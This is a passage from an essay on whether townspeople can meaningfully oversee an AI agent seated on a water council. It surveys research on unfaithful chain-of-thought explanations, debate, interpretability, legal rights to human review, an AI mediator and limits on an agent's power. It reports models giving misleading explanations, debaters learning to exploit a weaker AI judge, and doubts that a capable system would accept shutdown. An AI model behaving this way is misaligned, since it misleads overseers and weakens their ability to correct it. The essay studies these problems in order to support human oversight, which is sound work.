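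He thinks the most workable answer may be to combine legal limits with human enhancement. The law would restrict public algorithms to those the best human minds can follow, and enhancement would bring everyone else up to that level. The council might then have to give up the plan that keeps the dialysis ward supplied in September.

### Explanations in the AI's own words

A simpler remedy is to ask the agent why. Many AI models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a model can also explain its answer afterwards. A good explanation lets residents understand the agent's reasons and object to them. But residents also need to know whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the answer.

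One test is to slip a hint into a question and see whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that models often used such hints without mentioning them. Another test is to ask a model whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports that models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. Some models in commercial use did this up to 13 percent of the time, but the rate was 0.37 percent for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

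*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. The wetland problem is so hard that the agent would presumably need to write out its reasoning. That would make the long version more trustworthy, but the residents can only read the short one.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how useful explanations are. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They showed other AI models a question and a model's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a slightly different question, with and without its explanation. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

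gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 0.3. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, on subjects including heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. A second AI system might therefore be a poor substitute for the agent when the residents want to know why the agent proposed something.

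Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that with equal numbers on each side it would avoid active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Most people who read only the first answer would probably have found its explanation reasonable.

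Moral explanations may be especially easy to get wrong in this way. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) uses the term "moral ventriloquism" for models that use the language of mature moral reasoning without necessarily reasoning that way. The study draws on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who ranked moral reasoning from fear of punishment up to universal principles. Models almost uniformly used the language of the highest level, even when they appealed to different principles. They may have learned it in training as a style. An agent's talk of fairness and dignity is therefore weak evidence that it is reasoning well.

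A town that wanted to choose an agent for its faithfulness would have little evidence to base the choice on. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that, as of November 2026, no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some, but they test in different ways, and Google DeepMind doesn't report them systematically in its safety reports.

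### Looking inside the system and experimenting on it

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model from the numbers inside it, so that people don't have to rely on the model's own account. Some tools break these numbers down into features, such as a concept the model is representing, and others describe them in ordinary sentences. Council members could use such a tool to check the agent's explanation against what happened inside the system.

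Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three of these tools on naturally occurring behaviour. They first found odd answers and changed the prompts to see what caused them. Google's Gemma model, for instance, misread a piece of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two values were named "max" and "min". When the values were renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The researchers then asked a strong AI model to predict which changes would affect the answers, with or without the tools. None of the tools improved its predictions.

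The tools helped in earlier studies, where researchers trained a hidden quirk into a model and then looked for it. In the new tests, their output usually mentioned both the feature and the odd behaviour, but it identified one as the cause of the other for only 0.6 percent of the changes that had an effect. Better tools may do more, but for now, changing the prompt and looking at the result seems more informative.

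Residents could test the agent's explanation themselves. If the agent tells them that the wetland needs more water because the marsh feeds the wells, they can ask how it would divide the water if the farms had drilled deeper wells. If the wetland's share stays the same, the wells weren't the main reason. Residents can run this test without following forty thousand sequences of rainfall, and it gives someone with a hunch something definite to raise at the meeting. But it can't show whether the wells should matter as much as they do, and the residents have to think of the right fact to change.

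AI systems might also learn to predict the results of such tests. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter their own answers, and the models improved even on kinds of questions they hadn't been trained on. Training them to give fuller explanations produced mixed results.

### Reasons people share and reasons that only persuade them

If the residents accept the short explanation about the wells, they may share a reason with the agent, or the agent may have found a convenient way to get their votes. *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* argues that someone who approves a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it acts as an instrument of the system, because the only reason she could give is that the AI recommended it. Once she knows the reasons, she can compare them with her own principles, then adopt them or reject the recommendation.

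She can do this even if the explanation is unfaithful. If water from the marsh reaches the wells, that is a good reason to protect the marsh, whether or not it influenced the agent. The farmer can check the well levels himself. Faithfulness matters more for whatever the residents can't check. If the wells account for only a third of the wetland's share, the residents may still believe they account for all of it. They will then think they have examined an argument that they have mostly taken on trust.

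True statements can also be used to persuade. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, the chatbot that shifted people's moral ratings was instructed to act as a neutral, empathetic coach. To get a stricter rating, it was supposed to bring up considerations such as irreversible harm or neglected alternatives, preferably as questions. Many of those considerations may have been good ones, but the chatbot chose them to move people toward a particular rating.

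Accepting an explanation therefore doesn't show that people share the reason behind it. A better test is whether the agent would have given them the same information even if that information had supported a different plan. The agent could also tell the residents that the wells explain about a third of the wetland's share, and that it can't put the rest in a form they could check. The proposal might then win fewer votes, but the residents would know which part they were judging for themselves and which part they were taking on trust.

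### Two AI systems arguing before a judge

Another remedy is debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge, usually a person, decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Suppose one system defends the agent's plan and the other attacks it. The attacker picks the weakest step in the argument, the defender replies, and the attacker then picks the weakest part of the reply. They continue until they disagree about something small enough for the nurse to check, such as whether water released in March reached the wells by August. She doesn't have to follow the rest of the argument. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. It would restore the objection stage, because the attacker could find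 faults that no resident would notice. It works less well if an argument contains an error that even the attacker can't locate.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who had no help. The study tested only an asymmetry of information between debaters and judges.

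Two later experiments dealt with questions on which people already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds and answered the judge's questions. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was wrong about half the time.

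In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a series of experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The people read short debates in which Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and chose between two statements, one true and one false.

| Subject | Help people received | Right before | Right after |
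|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Science and technology | Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate did better than a single adviser in both experiments. The COVID-19 sceptics were also more accurate after debates than after hearing one adviser, but that difference could be due to chance. In the second experiment, the people who read debates started well below 50 percent accuracy, so even random guessing would have raised them to about 50 percent. Group discussion after the debate didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent afterwards.

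Whether debate works better than a single adviser depends on how often the adviser is wrong. The figures from Rahman and colleagues imply that people were right about 84 percent of the time when the single adviser argued for the truth, and about 37 percent of the time when it argued for a falsehood. If those rates held in general, an adviser that argued for the truth more than about 70 percent of the time would leave people better informed than debate did. An honest and very capable agent might therefore do better alone. But the residents can't check how often it is right about the wetland, and debate gives them some protection in case it is often wrong.

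It is also unclear whether debate works when the debaters are far more capable than the judge. Carro and colleagues tested AI judges as well as human ones. With debate, the accuracy of GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but that of a small version of Gemma fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is only somewhat weaker than the debaters. Human judges did benefit, though the debaters were presumably far more capable than they were, and small models differ from people in many other ways. The questions were hard mainly because they were unfamiliar, and answering them did not require following a long chain of reasoning.

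### Debates about values

People disagreed about the COVID-19 claims, but each claim was either true or false. Researchers have no established answer for a claim such as "the orchard matters more than the herons", so they can't say whether a judge who changes her mind about it has become more accurate. The debaters might also both make only true statements, leaving neither with a lie to expose. Their disagreement might narrow to how much ten pairs of herons are worth, which the nurse can't determine by checking a well log.

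A debate that ended there could still be useful, because it would show the residents that the plan depends on the value of the herons, and they could take up that question themselves. This would require the debaters to bring out the real disagreement, but training might teach them to say whatever wins.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an experiment that trained AI debaters to argue before a weaker AI judge. It concludes that with current methods, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. The paper warns that results may differ on tasks involving value judgments.

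*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested debate on subjective questions. The researchers recorded which side each model favoured, described to it a judge who held the opposite view, and let it choose which side to argue. Models tended to choose the judge's side. They were more persuasive when they argued for their own view, but raters who compared the arguments directly considered the ones models made against their own view better. A council that picked the most persuasive debater might therefore not be picking the best argument. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage.

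Researchers can study moral discussion without deciding which answers are right by measuring how well people support their claims. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) did this for groups discussing moral questions with or without an AI teammate. Human participants averaged 0.86 on its measure of reasoning when the AI was supportive, 0.77 when it argued against them and 0.76 when there was no AI, so opposition alone didn't seem to help. The supportive AI may have helped people put their reasons into words, which would be useful to the farmer with his grandmother's trees, but people can also give better reasons for a mistaken view.

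### An advocate for each resident

Danaher's personal AI partner could also speak for its owner. An advocate for one of the farmers would ask him what he cares about, study the agent's plans and object on his behalf. The advocate could answer three hundred amendments overnight. It might also help him add to the agenda by finding the fallow payments that the agent left off its shortlist.

Some results on AI judges suggest a risk in letting advocates settle questions among themselves. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges conflicting beliefs and had them discuss each question in panels of seven. When all the judges on a panel were copies of one model, outvoted judges who were right gave up their answer 16.5 percent of the time, while outvoted judges who were wrong corrected theirs only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personalities, the figures were 11.1 and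 27.8 percent. Unlike those judges, who were free to change their answers, an advocate would be instructed to keep to its position. Still, if all nine residents used the same company's model, their advocates might agree too readily with one another, and with the agent if it also ran on that model.

Having an advocate does not always mean taking part. A defendant takes part in her trial through a lawyer if she sets the aims, understands the main choices and can dismiss him. By the same standard, a farmer takes part if his advocate finds an objection, explains it to him and lets him decide whether to raise it. It doesn't matter much that he would never have thought of the objection himself, since people often get their best arguments from friends.

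Suppose instead that the advocate wins him more water with an argument that only the agent understands. His interests are safe and he may be delighted, but his judgment has played no part in the result. He also can't tell whether the advocate gave up something he would have wanted to keep, such as his grandmother's trees. If all nine residents were in this position, ten AI systems would deliberate about the valley, and the residents would learn the decision afterwards. This would violate Habermas's condition that nobody else can give a person's "yes" or "no", even if every advocate did its job perfectly.

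A more modest use of AI leaves the speaking to the resident. In *Bridging the Divide*, Willis (2026) proposes using language models for low-risk practice in testing reasons, rehearsing arguments and exploring opposing views before facing other people. The farmer could practise explaining why giving up the trees would break faith with his grandmother, hear how the accountant might reply, and then make the case himself at the meeting. This would help him offer reasons and perhaps answer his neighbours' objections, but it would not help him judge the agent's argument about the wetland.

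### Several models side by side

A single recommendation can look like the only reasonable answer even if it depends on disputed values. In *Designing with Uncertainty*, Delacroix proposes "ensemble interfaces", which show users the answers of several models trained on different data. Engineers often average the outputs of several models to reduce error, but Delacroix would keep the answers separate and document why they differ, so that people can see the value judgments behind them.

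The proposal depends on distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. More information could settle how fast water moves from the marsh to the wells, but not what the valley owes its farm families, because reasonable people interpret the same facts differently. A confidence score may suit a forecast of water levels, but calling a division 80 percent likely to be fair would be misleading. Delacroix also wants communities to be able to adjust the systems and decide together how the systems express doubt, since no designer could work that out in advance.

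On the council, one model might allocate 30 percent of the water to the wetland, another 22 percent and a third 15 percent. If the first figure includes the value of the herons for their own sake and the third includes only people's enjoyment of them, the residents have found a question they can discuss without help. They would regain some control over the agenda and could weigh the competing values themselves.

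Ensemble interfaces are a design idea, and there is no evidence yet that they would improve a real discussion. All three answers could still omit the fallow payments, and whoever chose the models would have much the same power as someone who drew up a shortlist. The differences between the answers also might not reflect values. A model that swerves to spare women but not men may be following a quirk of its training, and the residents would need to change some facts and ask again to find out.

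If the models gave different answers because they handled the principle of fair risk differently, the residents would have three arguments they couldn't follow instead of one. They would at least know the answer is disputed, but they would have to choose between the models by reputation or by which answer they liked best.

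## Remedies that change who decides and how

If the residents can't tell which argument about the wetland is right, the town could change the procedure so that they don't have to. For example, it might keep some decisions entirely for people, or have the agent help the nine talk to one another without making proposals of its own. The capacity gap would remain, but the town's decisions might depend on it less.

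### Decisions that call for a human

People often defend human decision-making by pointing to machines' mistakes. The philosopher Jen Semler has an argument that would apply even to a machine that judged as well as any person. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, imagines AI systems that reason competently about morality and act for moral reasons but have no conscious experience. It might seem that people should be indifferent between such a system and an equally competent human, just as they should be indifferent between two equally good doctors. Semler rejects this because of two asymmetries:

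- **Moral status.** Both can wrong people, but people can wrong only the human. Semler assumes that a being without consciousness has no welfare or rights.
- **Affect.** A human can feel guilt and sympathy. The AI system can at most recognise such feelings and act accordingly.

In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler works out when these differences matter. A customer who asks a car mechanic to move her up the queue because her cat is sick needs a fair hearing and a working car, and an artificial mechanic could give her both. A military commander, however, may send a soldier to her death. Soldiers and commanders need to trust each other, and people expect the commander to feel the weight of the order and live with it afterwards. Engineers could reprogram an artificial commander that gave a bad order, but it could never feel sorry. Semler would also keep AI systems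 off juries, partly because, unlike human jurors, they could not one day be defendants themselves.

In the valley, the pumping schedule is like the mechanic's queue, and the choice of which farm to ruin is more like the commander's order. If the accountant votes to cut off the farmer's water, she will keep meeting him at the shop, where he can blame her and she can feel ashamed. She also drinks from the same reservoir, so next year's council could vote against her.

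These are reasons to prefer a human decision-maker, and Semler leaves open whether they amount to a right. A dialysis patient might reasonably care more about having water than about whether the decision-maker can feel guilt. The reasons are also weaker if the human hasn't really made the decision, as when the accountant votes for the agent's plan on trust.

Semler thinks present AI systems aren't moral agents, which gives people another reason to keep moral decisions for themselves. A person who unjustly takes the farmer's water has wronged him and owes him an apology, but if present-day software takes it, his loss is more like storm damage, however accurate the software usually is. Semler would still let people delegate moral decisions when those affected have little at stake or agree to it. She also allows that it may sometimes be better to hand over what Danaher calls tragic choices,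 which leave a moral stain whatever anyone decides. She treats these as rare, but a choice between a family's farm and a wetland might be one of them.

### Legal rights to human review

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. Under the first two, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

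The article would probably do little for the farmer. Nine people vote on the division, so the agent doesn't decide alone, and a plan for a whole valley isn't obviously a decision about one man's data. A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice might help him. It held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, and a court might reason similarly if the residents approved everything the agent proposed. Guidance from European data protection authorities also says that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and the residents have the authority but perhaps not the competence.

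Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override it and stop it. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but that year the EU agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

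The act requires oversight in proportion to the risk, so a court might accept an overseer who knows roughly how reliable the agent is and can switch it off. If a court instead required that someone be able to interpret the agent's reasoning about the wetland, nobody could lawfully use that reasoning. The residents would then be choosing among simpler plans, which could harm the dialysis ward in the same way as Danaher's legal limit on algorithms.

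### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

A right to human review is useful only if reviewers notice errors. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced group fell less, from 82 percent to 46 percent.

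Adding a person can also make a good system worse. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. This is discouraging because the agent is supposed to be better than the residents, although few of the experiments involved anything like a council's moral judgment.

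Reviewers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault gave some families the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that the staff were more likely to go against the score when it was wrong, though nobody had told them about the fault. The staff could look at the caller's report and the family's records, which gave them grounds for doubt that didn't come from the software.

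That gives the council a way to decide what to review. The farmer who has recorded the river's height for twenty years might well catch a bad forecast, and the nurse would notice a plan that counted too few patients. But the residents have no separate evidence about the principle of fair risk, so they would be in the same position as the inexperienced radiologists.

### A smaller job for the agent

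The town could take away the agent's vote and make it an adviser. This would change less than it seems to, because one vote in ten rarely decides anything and most of the agent's influence comes from its proposals. Changing the order of business might matter more. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the procedure made them think first, for instance by having them decide before seeing the advice, though they liked these procedures less. On the council, each resident could hand in a rough division before the agent presented its own. The council would then know from the start about the farmer's idea of paying people to leave fields fallow.

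A narrow mandate could limit the agent to forecasts and pumping schedules. Rost warns that a successful system tends to take on more work, so the town would also need someone to enforce the limits. Even a pumping schedule can ruin a farm, so the mandate could also require that any schedule expected to deprive a household of its living go to the residents automatically.

Renewal dates change who has to make a case. If the agent serves until someone removes it, a resident who feels uneasy has to find grounds for an objection. A mandate that ends every October instead requires the agent's supporters to justify keeping it. They can point to the hospital's supply and the state of the wells, but they would have to admit where nobody has been able to judge the agent's work.

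A slower pace would give the residents time to read three hundred amendments, but delay does harm during a drought. The council could put the agent's division into effect for only thirty days while the residents study it, though its expiry would not help a farmer whose trees died in the third week.

### Rules that people can read

The philosopher Luca Rivelli would let AI help people find possible answers to a moral question but never let it justify one. He borrows the distinction from Hans Reichenbach, who separated the way scientists come up with a hypothesis from the grounds on which they accept it. Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, sets five conditions for legitimate AI assistance:

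- Identifiable people supply the decisive moral premises and endorse the final justification.
- The AI drafts and suggests options, and its output carries no weight of its own as a reason.
- Every proposal takes the form of a clear procedure that people can check step by step.
- People alone decide whether to accept it, and they record their reasons and any dissent.
- They monitor the results and must revise or withdraw the procedure if it doesn't work as expected.

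On the council, a small group of residents might begin with the principle that nobody should lose a livelihood if others can share the loss. With the agent's help, they would turn this principle into several possible rules. One rule might give the hospital its full supply and cut every farm's supply by the same percentage if the reservoir is below 40 percent on July 1. Other residents would then debate the rules without the agent in the room. The pumps would operate according to the rule they chose, and the agent would have no control over the pumps.

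The farmer would get reasons from people who had to write them down and could defend them. A written rule would also let him plan his year. But the agent would still influence which rules reached the second group, much as it did with its shortlist. The group couldn't ask the agent follow-up questions during the debate, although Rivelli lets the group reject every proposal and ask for new ones.

Rivelli gives three arguments for keeping people in charge, and he thinks any one of them would be enough. First, an AI system can't derive what ought to be done from data alone, even if the data includes moral writing, because someone has to choose among the theories in it. Second, a mathematical result called the no-free-lunch theorem implies that every learner needs prior assumptions, and he says accountable people should choose those assumptions for a machine that learns ethics. Third, applying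 a principle to a real situation takes the judgment of people who are in it.

The first two parts apply to people too. The nurse didn't derive her values from data alone, and her upbringing gave her assumptions she never chose. This shows that moral reasoning needs starting assumptions, but not that human ones are better. His demand for accountability is more persuasive, because the farmer can question the people who chose the principle.

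Rivelli's rules would also need to be short enough for people to understand. He wants deterministic procedures, which always give the same output for the same input, partly because he considers language models too unpredictable to control anything critical. But a deterministic procedure can still be hard to understand. Lean checks the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof deterministically, and people still can't follow most of them. Rivelli's conditions exclude the agent's best plan if it would fill sixty thousand pages as a rule.

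Some of these ideas have reached AI companies. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, a 37-page document meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Under the draft, the models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must count any breach of the code as a failure (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft also ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

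An agent that followed this code would let the residents switch it off, which matters because Rost found no way to guarantee that a very capable system would. How the agent would handle the wetland is less clear. It could give the short explanation, which people can understand but leaves out most of the reasoning, or it could drop the plan because it can't explain it fully. Ranking control above capability seems to favour dropping the plan, and the town would then go without whatever the plan would have achieved.

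### An AI mediator

The agent could help the residents find a division they agree on instead of proposing one itself. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system for this purpose, called the Habermas Machine, and described it in *Science* in 2024.

Each person in a small group writes down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings to choose the draft with the most support. The members write criticisms of this draft, and the system produces a revised statement. The members then say which version they prefer.

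The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one comparison, a member of each of 75 groups of about six people acted as a human mediator and wrote a rival statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Independent judges also rated the machine's statements as clearer and fairer, and groups were less divided after the process. The revised statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority position. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of about 200 people produced similar results.

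The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional. The machine also couldn't check facts or keep a discussion on topic. Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, worried that some minorities might be too small to influence the group's statement even though the result could affect them most. She also pointed out that participants, who never spoke to one another, had no chance to explain their feelings, which is one way people come to sympathise with the other side.

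Governments have used AI in larger discussions where participants talk to each other. In 2024 Taiwan sent 200,000 text messages inviting people to help decide what to do about fake investment advertisements. It then brought together 447 citizens online in 44 groups of about ten. AI systems transcribed and helped run the discussions, and combined the proposals. The organisers reported more than 85 percent support for the final package, and parliament passed the resulting amendments within months. There was no comparison group without AI, so it is hard to say how much the AI contributed.

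One important advantage of a mediator for the water council is that each resident can tell whether a statement represents what they think, even though they can't tell whether the agent's argument about fair risk is sound. A mediator would also meet Habermas's requirement that people give their own "yes" or "no", because it only predicts the residents' answers before they give them.

But the mediator would work with what the nine already believe. None of them knew that the marsh feeds the wells, so a statement built from their opinions wouldn't mention it. Herons and people not yet born have no opinions to include. The farmer might also find himself in Garson's minority, the only one of the nine to object to a statement about "shared sacrifice" when only he would lose his land.

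The mediator would also have a good deal of power. Among thousands of drafts that all nine might sign, some would give the wetland 15 percent of the water and others 25. Even an honest mediator could favor one division without noticing, and the residents would see only the draft it chose. The town could ask for three drafts with different divisions, each likely to win broad support, so that the residents at least choose the division themselves.

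### Institutions that give people a hearing

None of these procedures will do much for a resident if the others don't listen to her. Miranda Fricker hoped that hearers could learn to notice their prejudices and correct for them. In a 2012 article, Elizabeth Anderson argued that this isn't enough and that epistemic justice must also be a virtue of institutions. People often can't detect their own biases, and many reasonable judgments can add up to an injustice, much as many fair trades can add up to great inequality. Institutions can do what individuals can't, such as hiding names from reviewers or giving hearers enough time, since people in a hurry rely more on stereotypes. Anderson also wanted institutions to bring separate groups together to inquire on equal terms.

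The council could set aside time for residents' objections before the agent speaks, require a written answer to each one, and have someone check the farmer's river log before anyone discounts it. These rules would prevent most of the faults in the altered versions of the council, in which the agent ignored or misjudged people, but they wouldn't help the residents assess the answers.

Rules of debate may also come too late if the available concepts are already slanted. In *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation*, Pottle (2024) gives the example of American opponents of the death penalty, who have made progress by arguing that courts sometimes convict innocent people. That argument doesn't challenge the idea of retribution, so people who reject retribution itself still struggle to be heard. Pottle proposes equal epistemic participation as an ideal for the institutions, such as news media,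 that supply a society's shared concepts. Applying this ideal mainly means identifying and correcting whatever causes some groups to get too little attention.

If the agent has written the council's briefing papers for three years, everyone may now say "attachment to property", even the farmer who once objected to the phrase. The residents could follow Pottle and write the headings themselves, then have the agent write the text under them.

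Pottle also describes a common view of equality in deliberation, that each speaker's influence should match the strength of their reasons. Among people, this protects a poor farmer with a good argument from a rich one with a bad argument. Applied to the council, it would give the agent nearly all the influence over the wetland, because the agent has the strongest reasons, and nobody could complain of unequal treatment. Pottle instead bases citizens' claim to take part on their being political equals, however much or little they know. That protects the residents' seats, but others still need only consider their contributions on their merits. Any share the residents have in the result has to come from their standing as people who must live with it.

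Hantula, Vahti and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic rights in the age of artificial intelligence*, apply the idea of equal participation to AI development itself. Their memorandum for Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, adapts four rights from the communication scholar Hannu Nieminen:

| Right | What everyone should have | What it would give the residents |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Relevant and truthful information about AI | The agent's test results and who owns it |
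| Competence and skills | An equal chance to understand AI's possibilities and problems | Training in what the agent can and can't do |
| Participation | An equal chance to influence decisions about AI's values and direction | A say in whether to seat the agent and on what terms |
| Freedom from undue influence | An equal chance to form opinions without manipulation | Advice on all this from someone other than the seller |

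Hantula and colleagues are mainly concerned with the power of large technology companies. The rights they propose wouldn't make the argument about fair risk easier to follow, but they could help with the earlier decision about whether to use the agent. Residents can ask who profits from the agent, what happened in other valleys and how hard it would be to remove, and a town that denied them the answers would be excluding them unnecessarily.

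Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, argue that meaningful human control over a system takes more than someone being able to intervene. It has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the whole arrangement of people and machines to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that its behaviour changes when their reasons do. The tracing condition requires at least one person to understand what the system can do and accept moral responsibility for its behaviour. Epistemic injustice undermines tracking. For example, if a hospital's pain-management software can't register what a patient says about her pain, her reasons don't affect the decision.

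An agent whose reasoning people couldn't follow might still meet both conditions. The tracking condition requires the farmer's reasons to make the right kind of difference to what the agent proposes, but he doesn't have to understand how it used them. A very capable agent might respond to those reasons better than his neighbours do. He could partly check this by asking what the agent would propose if a company had planted the trees last year. The tracing condition requires someone to know the agent's abilities and limits, which is easier than understanding each argument. But a kind king who listens to everyone would also meet the tracking condition, even though his subjects couldn't make him listen.

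The 6-Pack of Care, a framework developed at Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI, is meant to limit an AI's power as well as make it attentive. It addresses the possibility that AI will become thousands of times faster than people and tend humanity as a gardener tends a garden. To prevent this, it turns the political theorist Joan Tronto's ethics of care into six principles for AI systems. A system should notice the needs of those closest to a problem (attentiveness), make commitments that others can hold it to (responsibility), do the work safely and well (competence), and accept correction from the people it serves (responsiveness). Among many systems, shared rules should make cooperation easy (solidarity), and each system should stay local and limited, like the spirit of a particular river in Japanese tradition (symbiosis).

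The last principle would help the valley most. The framework calls for caps on AI systems' resources, expiry dates, agreements not to expand, and a new democratic decision before any change in their scope, because it doesn't rely on the systems to limit themselves. An agent that served only this reservoir could not use its success to take over the county's roads, but it could still out-argue the nine residents about the reservoir. The framework would also train systems to seek approval from groups that usually disagree. But people in the laptop experiments followed advice without checking the reasons closely, so broad approval might not show that anyone had judged the plan.

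### A veto without understanding

Most of these arrangements let people make the final decision, and critics can object that this is worth little if people don't understand what they are deciding. The residents' veto is a formality if they approve everything, and it may do harm if they block plans they can't judge.

The harm can be large even if the residents judge slightly better than chance. Suppose they would veto 60 percent of the agent's bad plans and 40 percent of its good ones. If 5 plans in every 100 are bad, the residents stop 3 of those but also 38 of the 95 good ones, so only about one veto in fourteen is justified. If half the plans were bad, they would stop 30 bad plans and 20 good ones, and the veto would seem much more sensible. So the better the agent is, the more harm a poorly informed veto does, and that harm might fall on the patients in the dialysis ward.

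The best reply comes from Philip Pettit's theory of freedom as non-domination. Pettit imagines a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, but only while the master allows it, so he isn't free. On this view, the residents could be unfree under an agent that made excellent decisions if they had no control over its power. Even a veto they hardly ever use gives them some control, because the agent's plans take effect only with their permission.

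Rost objects that people can't control a power unless they can tell when it is acting arbitrarily. This is a serious problem for control over particular decisions, because the residents can't know whether this year's share for the wetland is arbitrary. They can still control whether the agent has any power at all, just as a patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning can refuse the operation. This is much less than equal participation, since a person can refuse without having contributed anything to the decision. But being able to refuse gives the agent's makers a reason to keep the residents' trust, and it protects the residents if the assumption that the agent is honest turns out to be wrong.

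Pettit also offers a test of whether people have enough control over their government. When a decision goes against them, they should be able to see it as tough luck and not as the result of someone's hostile will. The farmer who loses his orchard might be able to see his loss this way if the council had agreed on the rules before anyone knew whose land would suffer, and if he had the same power as the others to end the agent's mandate. He would have more reason to be suspicious if the rules changed after the drought began.

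The residents must also be able to use their control in practice. If nobody in the valley remembers how to run the pumps, they can't safely remove the agent, even if its contract allows it. They would need to keep a plan they could carry out themselves and practise it, perhaps by dividing the water without the agent for one month in a wet year, when mistakes would do little harm.

A veto can also give some people power over others. The patients in the dialysis ward depend on nine residents who could reject a good plan out of pride, and if the patients can't contest a rejection, the residents dominate them. Pettit's theory therefore doesn't support an unlimited human veto. The town could set a minimum supply for the ward that no veto can reduce, and let any household that stands to lose its water or its land demand a second hearing. The residents could judge both rules for themselves, because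 neither depends on the argument they can't follow.
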